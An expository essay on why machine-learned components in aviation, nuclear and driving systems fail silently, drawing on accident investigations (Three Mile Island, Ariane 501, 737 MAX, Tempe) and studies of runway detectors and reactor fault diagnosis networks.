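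Some philosophers of computing argue that a deep learning model does not implement a specification in any of the usual senses, and that people should test its validity by experiment instead of evaluating its correctness. This fairly describes how engineers measure a network's error on images held back from training, but they still need to write a specification. To decide whether an average error of four pixels is acceptable, somebody has to know how an error of that size would affect the aircraft, and that information has to come from outside the experiment.

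### Three errors on the way to one runway

Buda and colleagues sort an ML system's errors into design, prediction and justification errors. Each kind has a plausible counterpart on a runway, though none of their cases involves a runway.

**An error of design** lies in the training sample or the training engine. It can be an inconsistency or an omission, which matches the older distinction between mistakes and failures. At some airports, aircraft may land only beyond a point a few hundred metres after the start of the pavement, which is shown by painted markings. Suppose the labellers were told to "mark the corners of the paved surface", but the guidance software treats the nearer corners as the start of the landing area. The network learns to find the corners of the pavement, so at an airport where the two places are 300 metres apart, an aircraft on the usual three-degree path flies about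 16 metres too low. The network's test score is still excellent, because the same people labelled the test pictures in the same way. An example of an omission would be leaving pictures that face a low sun out of the training sample.

**An error of prediction** is a mismatch between the network's output and the truth for a given input. It can happen even when the training pictures are varied and correctly labeled. For example, a wet taxiway may reflect the sky and look brighter than the runway beside it, so the network outlines the taxiway instead. Engineers can detect this kind of error directly if they have the picture and know where the runway was.

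**An error of justification** is a correct output for a bad reason, as when a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The runway network could make this error if all its training pictures came from aircraft already following a radio landing beam. The runway would be near the middle of every picture, so the network could learn to place the corners there while making little use of the pavement's edges. Its outputs would be correct on test pictures from the same flights. But if a crosswind pushed an aircraft to one side, the network would still report a runway straight ahead, and the autopilot would receive no instruction to correct the drift.

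These kinds of error overlap. The centred runway is an error of design in the data, an error of justification in the model and, when wind puts the runway off centre, an error of prediction. The classification is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for counting them. A larger test set of the same sort may expose more misread taxiways, but it will not expose the bad labels or the dependence on centred pictures, because it has the same flaws.

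Buda and colleagues also describe chains of approximations, in which the error can grow at every link. A neural network that diagnoses reactor faults is a likely example. Real loss-of-coolant accidents are rare, so developers would probably train the network on a plant simulator. The simulator approximates the plant, the training runs cover only some of the conditions it can simulate, and the network approximates those runs. If the simulated pressure falls faster than the real pressure would, a network that matches the simulator perfectly may still misidentify the fault in the plant.

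### Are prediction errors inevitable?

Buda and colleagues argue from the no-free-lunch theorem that prediction errors are inevitable for ML systems. According to the theorem, all methods of learning to classify do equally well on new inputs, averaged over all possible data sets. They infer that a model that performs well on some inputs must perform badly on others.

For example, suppose a network has to decide whether each of two new pictures contains a runway. There are four possibilities: both do, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If the network answers "runway" twice, it gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 answers right across the four cases, an average of 1. If it answers "no runway" twice, it gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 right, which also averages 1. The other two pairs of answers average 1 as well.

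But in the real world, runways are long rectangles that follow the laws of perspective, which makes some answers far more likely than others. The theorem gives a world with these regularities no more weight than one where the labels follow no pattern. It shows that no learning method can guarantee good results without assumptions about the problem, which is an important warning for anyone who trusts a network outside its operational design domain. The theorem does not imply that a given network must err on a given task. If a task has a finite list of inputs, for example, a large enough network could reproduce the correct answer for each one, and engineers could check them all.

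Buda and colleagues make better arguments than this one. A network learns an approximation from a limited number of examples, with no guarantee that the approximation is good for every input. They also cite the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the information it receives. Suppose haze hides the painted markings on two runways, so that their pictures are identical, and 90 of every 100 such pictures show the first runway. The best possible network would always choose the first runway and be wrong in 10 cases out of 100. More training could not lower this error rate, because the pictures lack the information needed to tell the runways apart.

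That limit depends on what the designers let the network observe. If the network also receives a satellite position, it may be able to tell the two runways apart. A rule against flying the approach in haze removes the case entirely. The definition of an error also matters, because some mismatch is almost certain for an output such as a corner position, but a corner that is half a pixel out harms nobody. These arguments give engineers good reason to expect some errors, but do not show that dangerous errors must occur within a well-chosen domain, or how often they would.

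### Does the specification really disappear?

An engineer could answer that the runway camera has plenty of specification. The aircraft must descend to the right piece of ground, and that requirement existed before anyone took a training image. The requirement also has jurisdiction in Turner's sense, because if the network outlines a taxiway instead of the runway, the engineers change the network, not the requirement.

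Buda and colleagues allow for this answer. When they consider the people who build and use a system, they define an implementation miscomputation as a case in which a lower level badly implements the designer's intentions. When accuracy is the concern, they use real-world facts to represent those intentions, so they also judge the model against something above it. Their claim is most convincing when limited to the point that no document states what the network must output for each picture, and nobody derived the weights from such a document. The levels above the network still exist, as examining the whole runway system shows.

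| Level | Content | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Land safely on the assigned runway | Nobody considered airports with parallel runways |
| Aircraft requirement | Know the aircraft's position to within a stated distance | The distance is too generous for a narrow runway |
| Network requirement | Place each corner within a few pixels of the true one | Corners can meet the limit while the position does not |
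| Pictures and labels | Examples that supply the remaining detail | Labels mark the pavement instead of the landing area |
| Training program | Loss function, step size, stopping rule | The loss lets accuracy at the far corners make up for errors at the near ones |
| Learned function | The frozen weights | The network outlines a wet taxiway |
| Installed system | Weights, code and circuits on board | Rounding alters the weights, or a chip fails |

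The third row shows how a fault can arise between two requirements that each look sound. Suppose the camera spreads 40 degrees over 2,000 pixels, so each pixel covers 0.02 degrees. From five kilometres away, a runway 45 metres wide is about 26 pixels across. The network's requirement allows an error of 3 pixels at each corner. If the network moves both near corners 3 pixels to the right, the runway appears about 5 metres to one side, which hardly matters at that range. If it moves the left corner 3 pixels left and the right corner 3 pixels right, the runway appears 32 pixels wide, and software that judges distance from width puts the aircraft about 4.1 kilometres away instead of 5. The network has met its requirement in both cases. The engineers made the error when they converted metres into pixels, so more training will not remove it.

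The engineer's answer is weaker for the row below. Training uses the labels as a specification, changing the weights whenever the network's output differs from them. But the labels also describe real runways, so people ought to correct any label that is wrong. The requirement to match "the true corners" does not help them notice such errors, because for most pictures the label is the only record of where those corners are.

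Some learned components do have a complete functional specification, such as the table of scores that the ACAS X networks imitate. The specification can still be wrong because of an error at a higher level of abstraction, in the mathematical model behind the table. If that model assumes that pilots react faster than they do, the table will produce late instructions, and a network that copies it perfectly will repeat them.

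Users can also take a system outside its specification. Buda and colleagues count this as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids the use and the system allows it anyway. They want to leave room for harmless inventions, such as the landscapes that a retired man in Japan painted in Excel. As a safety rule this would be too lenient, because an approach through wildfire smoke would not count if the designers had never thought of smoke and so had not forbidden it. An operational design domain instead excludes any condition that the designers have not included.

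## What do past accidents and recorded AI failures show?

The example of a runway-detection network that outlines a wet taxiway is invented. No published investigation appears to have attributed a fatal accident in civil aviation or nuclear power to a deep learning component.

This is weak evidence of safety, because very few such components could have killed anyone, and an investigator might never learn that a search tool had left out a document. A long record without deaths can also end suddenly. Uber's self-driving test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian on it in March 2018, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

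Investigators know more about accidents involving faulty designs written by people than about those involving machine-learned systems. Accidents at a nuclear plant, on a rocket and on an airliner all involved faults in what a system was designed to represent or assume. The Tempe crash also involved machine learning.

### Three Mile Island: a lamp that showed a command

Early on 28 March 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

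A lamp in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the lamp showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. Such a lamp misleads operators when the valve sticks, which is when they most need to know its position.

The lamp's specification did not match its purpose, so maintenance could not have fixed the fault. The lamp had been added in response to an incident a year earlier, in which the valve had also stuck open.

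The operators also relied on a second substitute, the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure. The vessel that held the reactor core had no water gauge, because in normal operation it was always full. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, staff assumed that the core was covered as long as the pressurizer's water level was high enough. During the accident, that level rose while the core lost water. The operators feared filling the system completely, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if they had not reduced the cooling.

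Several checks could have caught the problem earlier. Quality assurance rules covered only equipment classed as "safety-related", and the President's Commission found that the relief valve was not in that class. Valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, which did not tell its customers. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although a 1974 study had found that small leaks were much more likely and could do the same damage. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

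The core partly melted, and the commission put the cost at a billion dollars or more. The NRC estimates that about two million people nearby received an average extra dose of 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. The plant's later layers of defence held back nearly all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel.

An engineer who trains a diagnostic network on plant records could make the same mistake as the lamp's designers. If "valve closed" in those records means only that the control system sent the command to close, the network will learn to identify when the command was sent rather than whether the valve closed.

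### Ariane 501: old software on a new rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry board traced the loss to the rocket's motion-measuring unit, which ran software reused from Ariane 4.

One line of that software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number stayed well below that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the conversion failed and the unit shut itself down. A backup unit running the same software had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

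The code met the specification written for Ariane 4, but the specification for its reuse was faulty because it left out the new rocket's trajectory. Engineers had considered protecting seven such conversions against oversized numbers, but left three unprotected because they believed those values were physically limited or had a wide margin. Full-system tests could have revealed the problem, but they used a simulation of the measuring unit instead of the real one. The designers had planned the backup for random hardware failures, and it ran the same software, so it gave no protection against a design fault in that software.

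The rocket carried no crew and nobody was hurt, but the explosion destroyed four scientific satellites. The engineers had unknowingly moved a working part outside the conditions it was designed for, which are called the "operational design domain" when the part is a learned component.

### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. MCAS took this angle from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it back up, until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again reacted to a false reading, and 157 people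 died.

A sensor fault started each accident sequence, but the software responded to the false reading as specified. The more fundamental errors were in the requirements and the hazard assessment behind them. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. The FAA prohibits designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, so the lower rating made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

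Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator. US investigators found that the tests reproduced the nose's movement but not the sensor failure that caused it. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots faced several apparent problems at once. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ too much.

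### Tempe: a label that kept changing

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. An Uber test car was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h) under computer control, with one human operator in the driver's seat. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's recordings:

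| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
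| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The wrong labels were prediction errors. The NTSB notes that developers of automated driving rely on machine learning, but in its account of the crash, it focuses on how other parts of the system used the labels and does not analyse the model that produced them. Several rules in those other parts made the errors much more dangerous.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions. If an object is six metres to the left of the car's lane and, one second later, five metres to the left, it is moving toward the lane at a metre per second, whatever it is. Without the first position, it appears to be standing still. The system ignored Herzberg's earlier positions each time it relabelled her. It then predicted her movement from the label alone, on the assumption that a vehicle or bicycle would keep to its lane.

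Labeling the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing only if it kept identifying the person as a pedestrian and tracked their speed. The specification omitted jaywalking, even though Uber trained its operators to watch for it.

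The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and another rule then suppressed braking for one second in case the alarm was false. A further rule prevented maximum braking if the collision could no longer be avoided, even though braking hard could have reduced the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The system had detected her early enough to stop. It could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and needed 1.4 seconds to reach that limit, so it could have stopped the car from 45 mph in about 42 metres. The car was 74 metres away from her 3.9 seconds before impact.

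Uber had also arranged for the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, made by Volvo, to switch off in self-driving mode. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Simulations by Volvo suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The car reported no faults during the trip. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, found that Uber could put new software on public roads without a defined set of track tests. Five months before the crash, the company had also cut the operators in each car from two to one.

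The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight. Macrae reanalysed the crash using 48 reports and sorted the sources of risk into structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural ones. His account is compatible with the NTSB's and better explains why a company would build a car whose last defence was one person's attention. But he derived the five categories from a single crash, so they cannot show which kind of risk is most common.

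Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to brake even when a crash was unavoidable. It then replayed the sensor data from the crash and reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This test is good evidence that Uber fixed this sequence of errors. It is much weaker evidence that the software would handle another unusual pedestrian correctly, because the engineers already knew this scene when they ran the test.

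### What a collection of AI failures can count

These four accidents are useful because investigators reconstructed them in detail, but they cannot show how often such faults occur. Larger collections of AI failures might seem better suited to estimating how common they are.

Matthias Holweg, Rupert Younger and Yuni Wen studied the reputational risks of AI in 106 controversies, examining the cause of public concern and the organisation's response in each. According to a summary published by Saïd Business School (2022), privacy was the issue in half of the cases, biased predictions in 30 per cent and a lack of explanation in 14 per cent. In one privacy case, the AI company DeepMind used the records of 1.6 million hospital patients to develop an app without telling the patients.

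The percentages cover only failures that drew public criticism, because *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures* (Wen and Holweg, 2023) defines an ethical failure as one that violates social norms and draws such criticism. They therefore leave out failures that nobody notices. If a network overestimates the life of an engine part and the error goes undetected, it will draw no criticism until the part breaks, and perhaps not even then if investigators attribute the break to a flaw in the metal.

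This kind of selection can reverse the true proportions. If newspapers reported 100 of 200 privacy breaches but only 2 of 2,000 wrong maintenance estimates, a researcher who collected controversies would find far more privacy cases, although wrong estimates were ten times as common. The study also has no figure for how often people used the systems without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, and its percentages do not account for the severity of physical danger. These are not flaws in research about reputation, but they make the 106 cases poor evidence that privacy is the main danger of AI in a cockpit.

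Public criticism may not do much to correct failures either. Wen and Holweg compared how Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft reacted to similar complaints about facial recognition. IBM worked on its data and algorithms, while Amazon blamed customers, police and researchers for misusing its product. They found short-lived changes in share prices and public sentiment, but could not isolate a significant long-term effect. The study covered only four companies and one technology, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

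*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) gives investigators a checklist of 28 factors, but no percentages. It groups failures by whether the problem arose in the input, processing or output, and by whether developers left out something necessary or did something they should not have done. In one case, a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas stopped for a reversing truck but did not sound its horn. The attendant aboard could not sound it either, because company policy was to keep the manual controls locked away, and the truck scraped the shuttle. The paper lists this under situations the developers had left out.

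The Tempe crash would fit at least three of the factors: a missing scenario (the jaywalker), ambiguous input that the software failed to resolve, and a harmful interaction with another technical system (Volvo's brakes). Chanda and Banerjee accept that a failure can have several causes. However, their framework has investigators consider processing errors only after ruling out input errors. An investigator who applied this strictly could stop after finding that the jaywalking scenario was missing, and never discover that the software had discarded positions. Chanda and Banerjee chose their cases as illustrations and say that their list of factors is probably incomplete, so it is useful for suggesting where to look.

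Newer collections have a similar gap. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) classifies 202 incidents from 2023 and 2024, taken from AIAAIC, a large crowdsourced repository. It covers privacy and ethics, so it would not measure physical accidents even if reporting were perfect. The paper reports that developers and the organisations using AI rarely disclosed incidents themselves, so failures inside those organisations are under-represented.

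Safety engineers would learn most from those internal records if they covered more than collisions. According to the NTSB, Uber's own log listed 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months or so before Herzberg's death. In 33, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. In two, the Uber car hit a bollard or a parked car, and in the other two a passer-by damaged it while it was stationary. An engineer who counted collisions would have worried mostly about other drivers. A log of every object whose label changed several times as the car approached could have alerted engineers, before anyone was hurt, that the software was discarding the object's earlier positions.

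## Why can a neural network be wrong without raising an alarm?

A silent failure is a wrong output that looks valid and triggers no alarm. One occurred in Tempe, where Uber's test car recorded no fault while its software classified a pedestrian as a vehicle. "Vehicle" was a permitted label, so nothing in the output showed that it was wrong.

A broken sensor is often easier to catch than a wrong network output. Many industrial gauges send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the wire breaks, the current drops to zero, which no real pressure or temperature can produce, so a range check rejects it. The runway network multiplies and adds whatever brightness values it receives, so it returns eight numbers for a photograph of a car park just as it does for a runway. Software can reject corners that do not form a plausible runway shape, but the corners of a taxiway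 would pass that check.

Sensors can also fail without raising an alarm if they fail slowly. Ohemeng and Sheldon (2026), in *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data*, tested a statistical detector that measures how far a plant's combined readings are from normal operation. It flagged 96.6 per cent of the samples from simulated accidents. When they made the readings drift by half a standard deviation, it flagged only 1.5 per cent, hardly more than the 1 per cent of normal samples that it flags by mistake. Engineers can often find a drifting gauge by comparing it with a second one, because two gauges seldom drift alike. Comparing two copies of the runway network would not reveal an error, because both would return the same wrong corners for the same picture.

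### Conditions missing from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train a network and the data it receives in use. Training adjusts the network's weights only to reduce its error on the training pictures. If those pictures show runways by day, when a runway is often a pale strip on darker grass, weights that respond to pale strips reduce the error. At night the pavement is black and rows of lights mark its edges. The network still produces an output, but nothing in its training made that output correct.

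Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), a team from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, measured this effect on real photographs in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*. They trained a network to draw a box around the runway, using 1,000 daytime pictures from 19 airports, and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night-time pictures from eight other airports. They scored it by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more runways, draws fewer false boxes and places its boxes more accurately. The network scored 58.6 by day and 15.2 by night.

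In the night picture published as an example, this network draws no box. A missing box is the safer kind of error, because software can detect it and alert the crew to climb away. Average precision does not separate missing boxes from misplaced ones, so we cannot tell from the score how many of the night failures would have raised no alarm.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test by using computer-generated images. They trained a small, fast detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match the runway's true box. Two boxes matched if their overlap was at least 70 per cent of the total area they covered. A box of the right size passes if it is off to one side by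 a sixth of its width, but fails if it is off by a fifth.

The detector was wrong on 20 per cent of the original images. The team then used software to degrade the same images at three levels of severity.

| Degradation | Images wrong, mildest level | Images wrong, severest level |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 24% | 29% |
| Frosted blur | 27% | 41% |
| Excess brightness | 28% | 61% |
| Lens out of focus | 25% | 62% |
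| Random noise | 32% | 82% |

Artificial fog differs from real fog, and the stated domain covered only clear daylight, so nobody had claimed that the detector would work in the most severe of these conditions. The 20 per cent error rate on the original images is harder to excuse. Some of those images showed the aircraft outside the permitted approach path, but the published figures imply an error rate of about 20 per cent inside that path and 22 per cent outside it. Most of the errors therefore came from ordinary approaches to runways that were new to the detector. A larger network, or more than 22 training runways, might well reduce them.

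A network does not stop working at the edge of its domain either. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained a detector only on runways that the aircraft was correctly placed to approach. It still correctly detected 4,632 of the 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the permitted positions and angles. Engineers therefore cannot count on a detector to stop producing detections when it leaves the conditions they specified.

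### Clues that merely accompanied the right answer

The error of justification described earlier, in which a network gives the right answer for a bad reason, becomes dangerous when the clue the network relies on no longer coincides with the right answer. Researchers call such a clue a spurious feature.

Suppose every training airport has a row of bright approach lights leading to the runway. From five kilometres away, the lights are easier to see than the edges of the pavement, so weights that respond to lights reduce the loss fastest. Once the network can place the runway's corners correctly from the lights, the loss is small and so is its gradient, so training does little to make other weights respond to the pavement. The trained network might give each strip of ground 1 point for straight edges and 3 points for a row of lights. At every training airport, the runway would then get 4 points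 and the taxiway 1.

At a new airport, the approach lights are out of service and street lamps line a nearby road. The network now gives the runway 1 point and the road 4, so it picks the road by the same margin by which it used to pick the runway.

Real runway detectors show some evidence of such dependence. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same landing approaches with five tools, three based on satellite imagery and two flight simulators, and trained a detector on the pictures from each. The detector trained on pictures from the simulator X-Plane did well on new X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from the other four tools. Since the runways and aircraft positions were largely the same in every set, it probably depended on how X-Plane draws runways. The researchers attribute the poor results to X-Plane's three-dimensional runway models and textures.

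The dependence is not inevitable. Chigot and colleagues also trained a network only on X-Plane pictures, and it scored 59.0 on real daytime photographs, slightly better than the network trained on real ones. They suggest that it helped to start from a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs.

Spurious features can also mislead the software meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement (2025)* proposes a correction that doesn't require the misleading feature to be identified in advance, and reports an average improvement of 4.7 per cent over the next best method on a standard measure. The test pictures show subjects such as birds and cars, so how much the correction would help with runways is unknown.

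### Small changes that flip the answer

A change too small for a person to notice can make a network give the wrong answer. Suppose a picture has 10,000 brightness values between 0 and 1, and a very simple network multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "runway". If someone lowers the brightness by 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 wherever the weight is negative, each change reduces the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and all 10,000 together reduce it by 1. A picture of a runway that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the network no longer identifies the runway, although each brightness value has changed by only 1 per cent of its range.

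Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect on the total is 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times smaller, so a tester who adds faint random noise will probably miss the problem. Heavier noise does a lot of harm, as the table above shows. For small changes, a deep network behaves roughly like a single sum. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate which way to move each pixel, just as training calculates which way to move each weight.

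Researchers call inputs made in this way adversarial. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, describes two demonstrations. In one, four black and white stickers on a stop sign made a vision program read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In the other, changing a single pixel produced a wrong label. Both demonstrations are several years old, and neither involved an aircraft.

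An attacker would have to tamper with the picture or the ground to deceive a runway camera, and airports and airlines guard both. But demonstrations of such attacks matter even if nobody ever attempts one, because they show that a correct answer on a test picture does not guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one, unless a mathematical proof covers the range between them.

### Networks with the same score and different errors

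Equally accurate networks can contradict one another because many formulas can fit the same examples. This is called the Rashomon effect. For instance, "return the input" and "return the input squared" both fit the examples 0 → 0 and 1 → 1 perfectly, but for an input of 3 they return 3 and 9.

An experiment with simulated nuclear accidents shows how little an overall score can reveal about this. In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate MAAP, a program that simulates severe reactor accidents. MAAP is too slow for some safety studies, which need tens of thousands of simulated accidents. Their data came from 11,000 MAAP runs for one South Korean reactor design, all starting with the loss of the water system that cools pumps and other equipment. They kept 1,100 runs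 for testing.

The network receives the first readings and the times when pumps and emergency measures start or stop. It predicts ten quantities, such as pressure and water level, five minutes ahead. It then uses each prediction as the next input, so an early error can grow over the more than 800 steps needed to cover 72 hours.

The researchers scored each predicted accident with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than a flat line at the average value. They trained the same design four times from different random starting points. The median score was 0.947 and varied by only about 0.006, or less than 1 per cent, between the four networks. But 3.8 per cent of the test accidents scored below zero, and that share varied by 1.0 percentage point, or about a quarter of its value. An engineer who compared only the medians would have missed this difference in how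 often the networks failed.

The failure rate alone does not show whether the networks failed on the same accidents. Distribution shift cannot explain the failures, because the test accidents had the same reactor, initial fault and simulator as the training data. A separate check on how familiar each prediction looked screened out the failures, but it accepted only 37 per cent of accidents and sent the rest back to the MAAP simulator.

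Engineers can run several networks on each input and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery (2024)* examines this as one of three ways to handle kinds of fault that were absent from training. The method gives no warning in a common-cause failure, where the networks all make the same mistake.

### What a confidence figure measures

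Many networks report a percentage beside each answer, but a high percentage is not a reliable safeguard. To sort an input into a class, a network first calculates a score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Suppose a diagnostic network gives "coolant leak" a score of 4 and "faulty sensor" a score of 0. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the confidence in a leak is 54.6 ÷ 55.6, or 98.2 per cent. With scores of 12 and 0, it is 99.9994 per cent. Softmax calculates these percentages from the scores alone, so the same scores give the same percentages whether or not the readings resemble the training data. The percentages must also add up to 100, so none is left for the possibility that neither diagnosis is right.

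An unfamiliar input can even raise a network's confidence. If a network only multiplies by weights, adds, and replaces negative sums with zero, tripling every input triples every score. Scores of 4 and 0 become 12 and 0, and the larger gap makes the network more confident, even though the readings are now three times as large as any it was trained on.

The nuclear industry has long known about this problem. Uhrig (1995) argued that a system for diagnosing plant faults should answer "don't-know" when an event is outside its knowledge, and pointed out that the most popular kind of network had no measure of how close new data was to its training data.

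Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, tested a confidence cut-off on faults absent from training. They trained networks on 800 simulated vibration samples from a reactor coolant pump, covering normal running and three kinds of fault. The 2,000 test samples also included three unknown faults. An ordinary classifier has to assign every sample to one of the conditions it was trained on, so the researchers let it reject any sample whose highest softmax percentage fell below a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off on a different set of unknown faults. On average over five training runs, the classifier correctly classified or rejected 76.6 per cent of the test samples.

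Their own method compares each sample with what it has learned about each known condition, and rejects those that match none of them well. It reached 85.6 per cent on the same data. Adding a second kind of picture of the vibrations raised this to 99.7 per cent, but did not help the softmax cut-off. The gap was smaller on data from a laboratory test rig, where the cut-off reached 86.4 per cent and their method 97.1 per cent with the first kind of picture alone. None of the samples came from a pump in an operating plant, so the 99.7 per cent is best read as evidence against the cut-off, not as a figure to expect in service.

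The same weakness appears with accidents that affect the whole plant. Ohemeng and Sheldon cite a study in which Aseeri withheld entire families of simulated accidents from training. Given one known and one unknown accident, a refined confidence score called ODIN would pick out the unknown one about 82 times in 100 (a score of 0.819). Aseeri's own method would do so about 88 times in 100, but results varied enough between runs that the two ranges overlap.

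Runway detectors also give confidence figures. The one Dario and colleagues tested reported only boxes with a confidence above 0.695, but 13 per cent of those boxes were still wrong.

Engineers can calibrate a network by adjusting its confidence scores so that, for example, answers given with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. This is worth doing, but calibration holds only on average. Suppose a network gives 99 per cent confidence to its answer for each of 1,000 pictures and gets 990 right. It is perfectly calibrated on these pictures, even if the ten it gets wrong are the only ten that face a low sun.

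### Does learned perception fail because it ignores context?

Cummings argues that many of these failures stem from machine learning's reliance on bottom-up reasoning alone, which builds a picture of the world from sensory input. People, she says, also reason from the top down, using expectation to fill in what is missing. For example, a driver who sees snow over half of a lane marking infers where the rest of the line runs.

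She sorts tasks into four levels of increasing uncertainty. Keeping a car in its lane takes skill, stopping at a stop sign takes a rule, recognising the sign when leaves cover half of it takes knowledge, and making sense of several contradictory signs takes expertise. Learned systems can do well at the lowest level if their sensors work. Safety-critical work sometimes reaches the upper levels, so she concludes that it needs top-down reasoning, which only people can do for now. She doubts that collecting more data can solve the problem, because every new sensor and every new condition requires more.

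The runway network's failure at night is a good example of this, since a pilot expects to find a runway between two rows of lights. Another example is in the National Academies report. A drone controlled by a learned system beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but after a small change to the track, the human champions won easily.

More data helps more than Cummings allows, though. When Chigot and colleagues added simulated night scenes to the training set, their best network scored 43.8 on real night photographs without having trained on any. That recovers about two thirds of the original drop, and its daytime score also rose, to 67.5. Simulated pictures are cheap and come with accurate labels, which answers part of her objection about cost. But the network still did much worse by night than by day, and her objection still holds for conditions that nobody thought to simulate.

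*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP (2025)* applies a calibration method that adds a safety margin to each box the network predicts around a runway. In a simple version, engineers use 99 pictures that they held back from training, measure how far each predicted box would have to grow to contain the whole runway, and choose the 95th smallest of the 99 margins. A new box with that margin will contain the runway at least 95 per cent of the time, provided that the new picture comes from the same conditions as the 99. If those pictures were all taken by day, there is no guarantee at night.

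Part of her argument is out of date. She wrote in 2021 about machine learning in general, and the National Academies note that some researchers now credit large models with something close to reasoning. The runway detectors in these experiments are small networks that were not designed to reason, so their failures do not show whether a larger model would use context to find a runway in the dark. The experiments also did not show the same pictures to pilots, who sometimes mistake taxiways for runways too.

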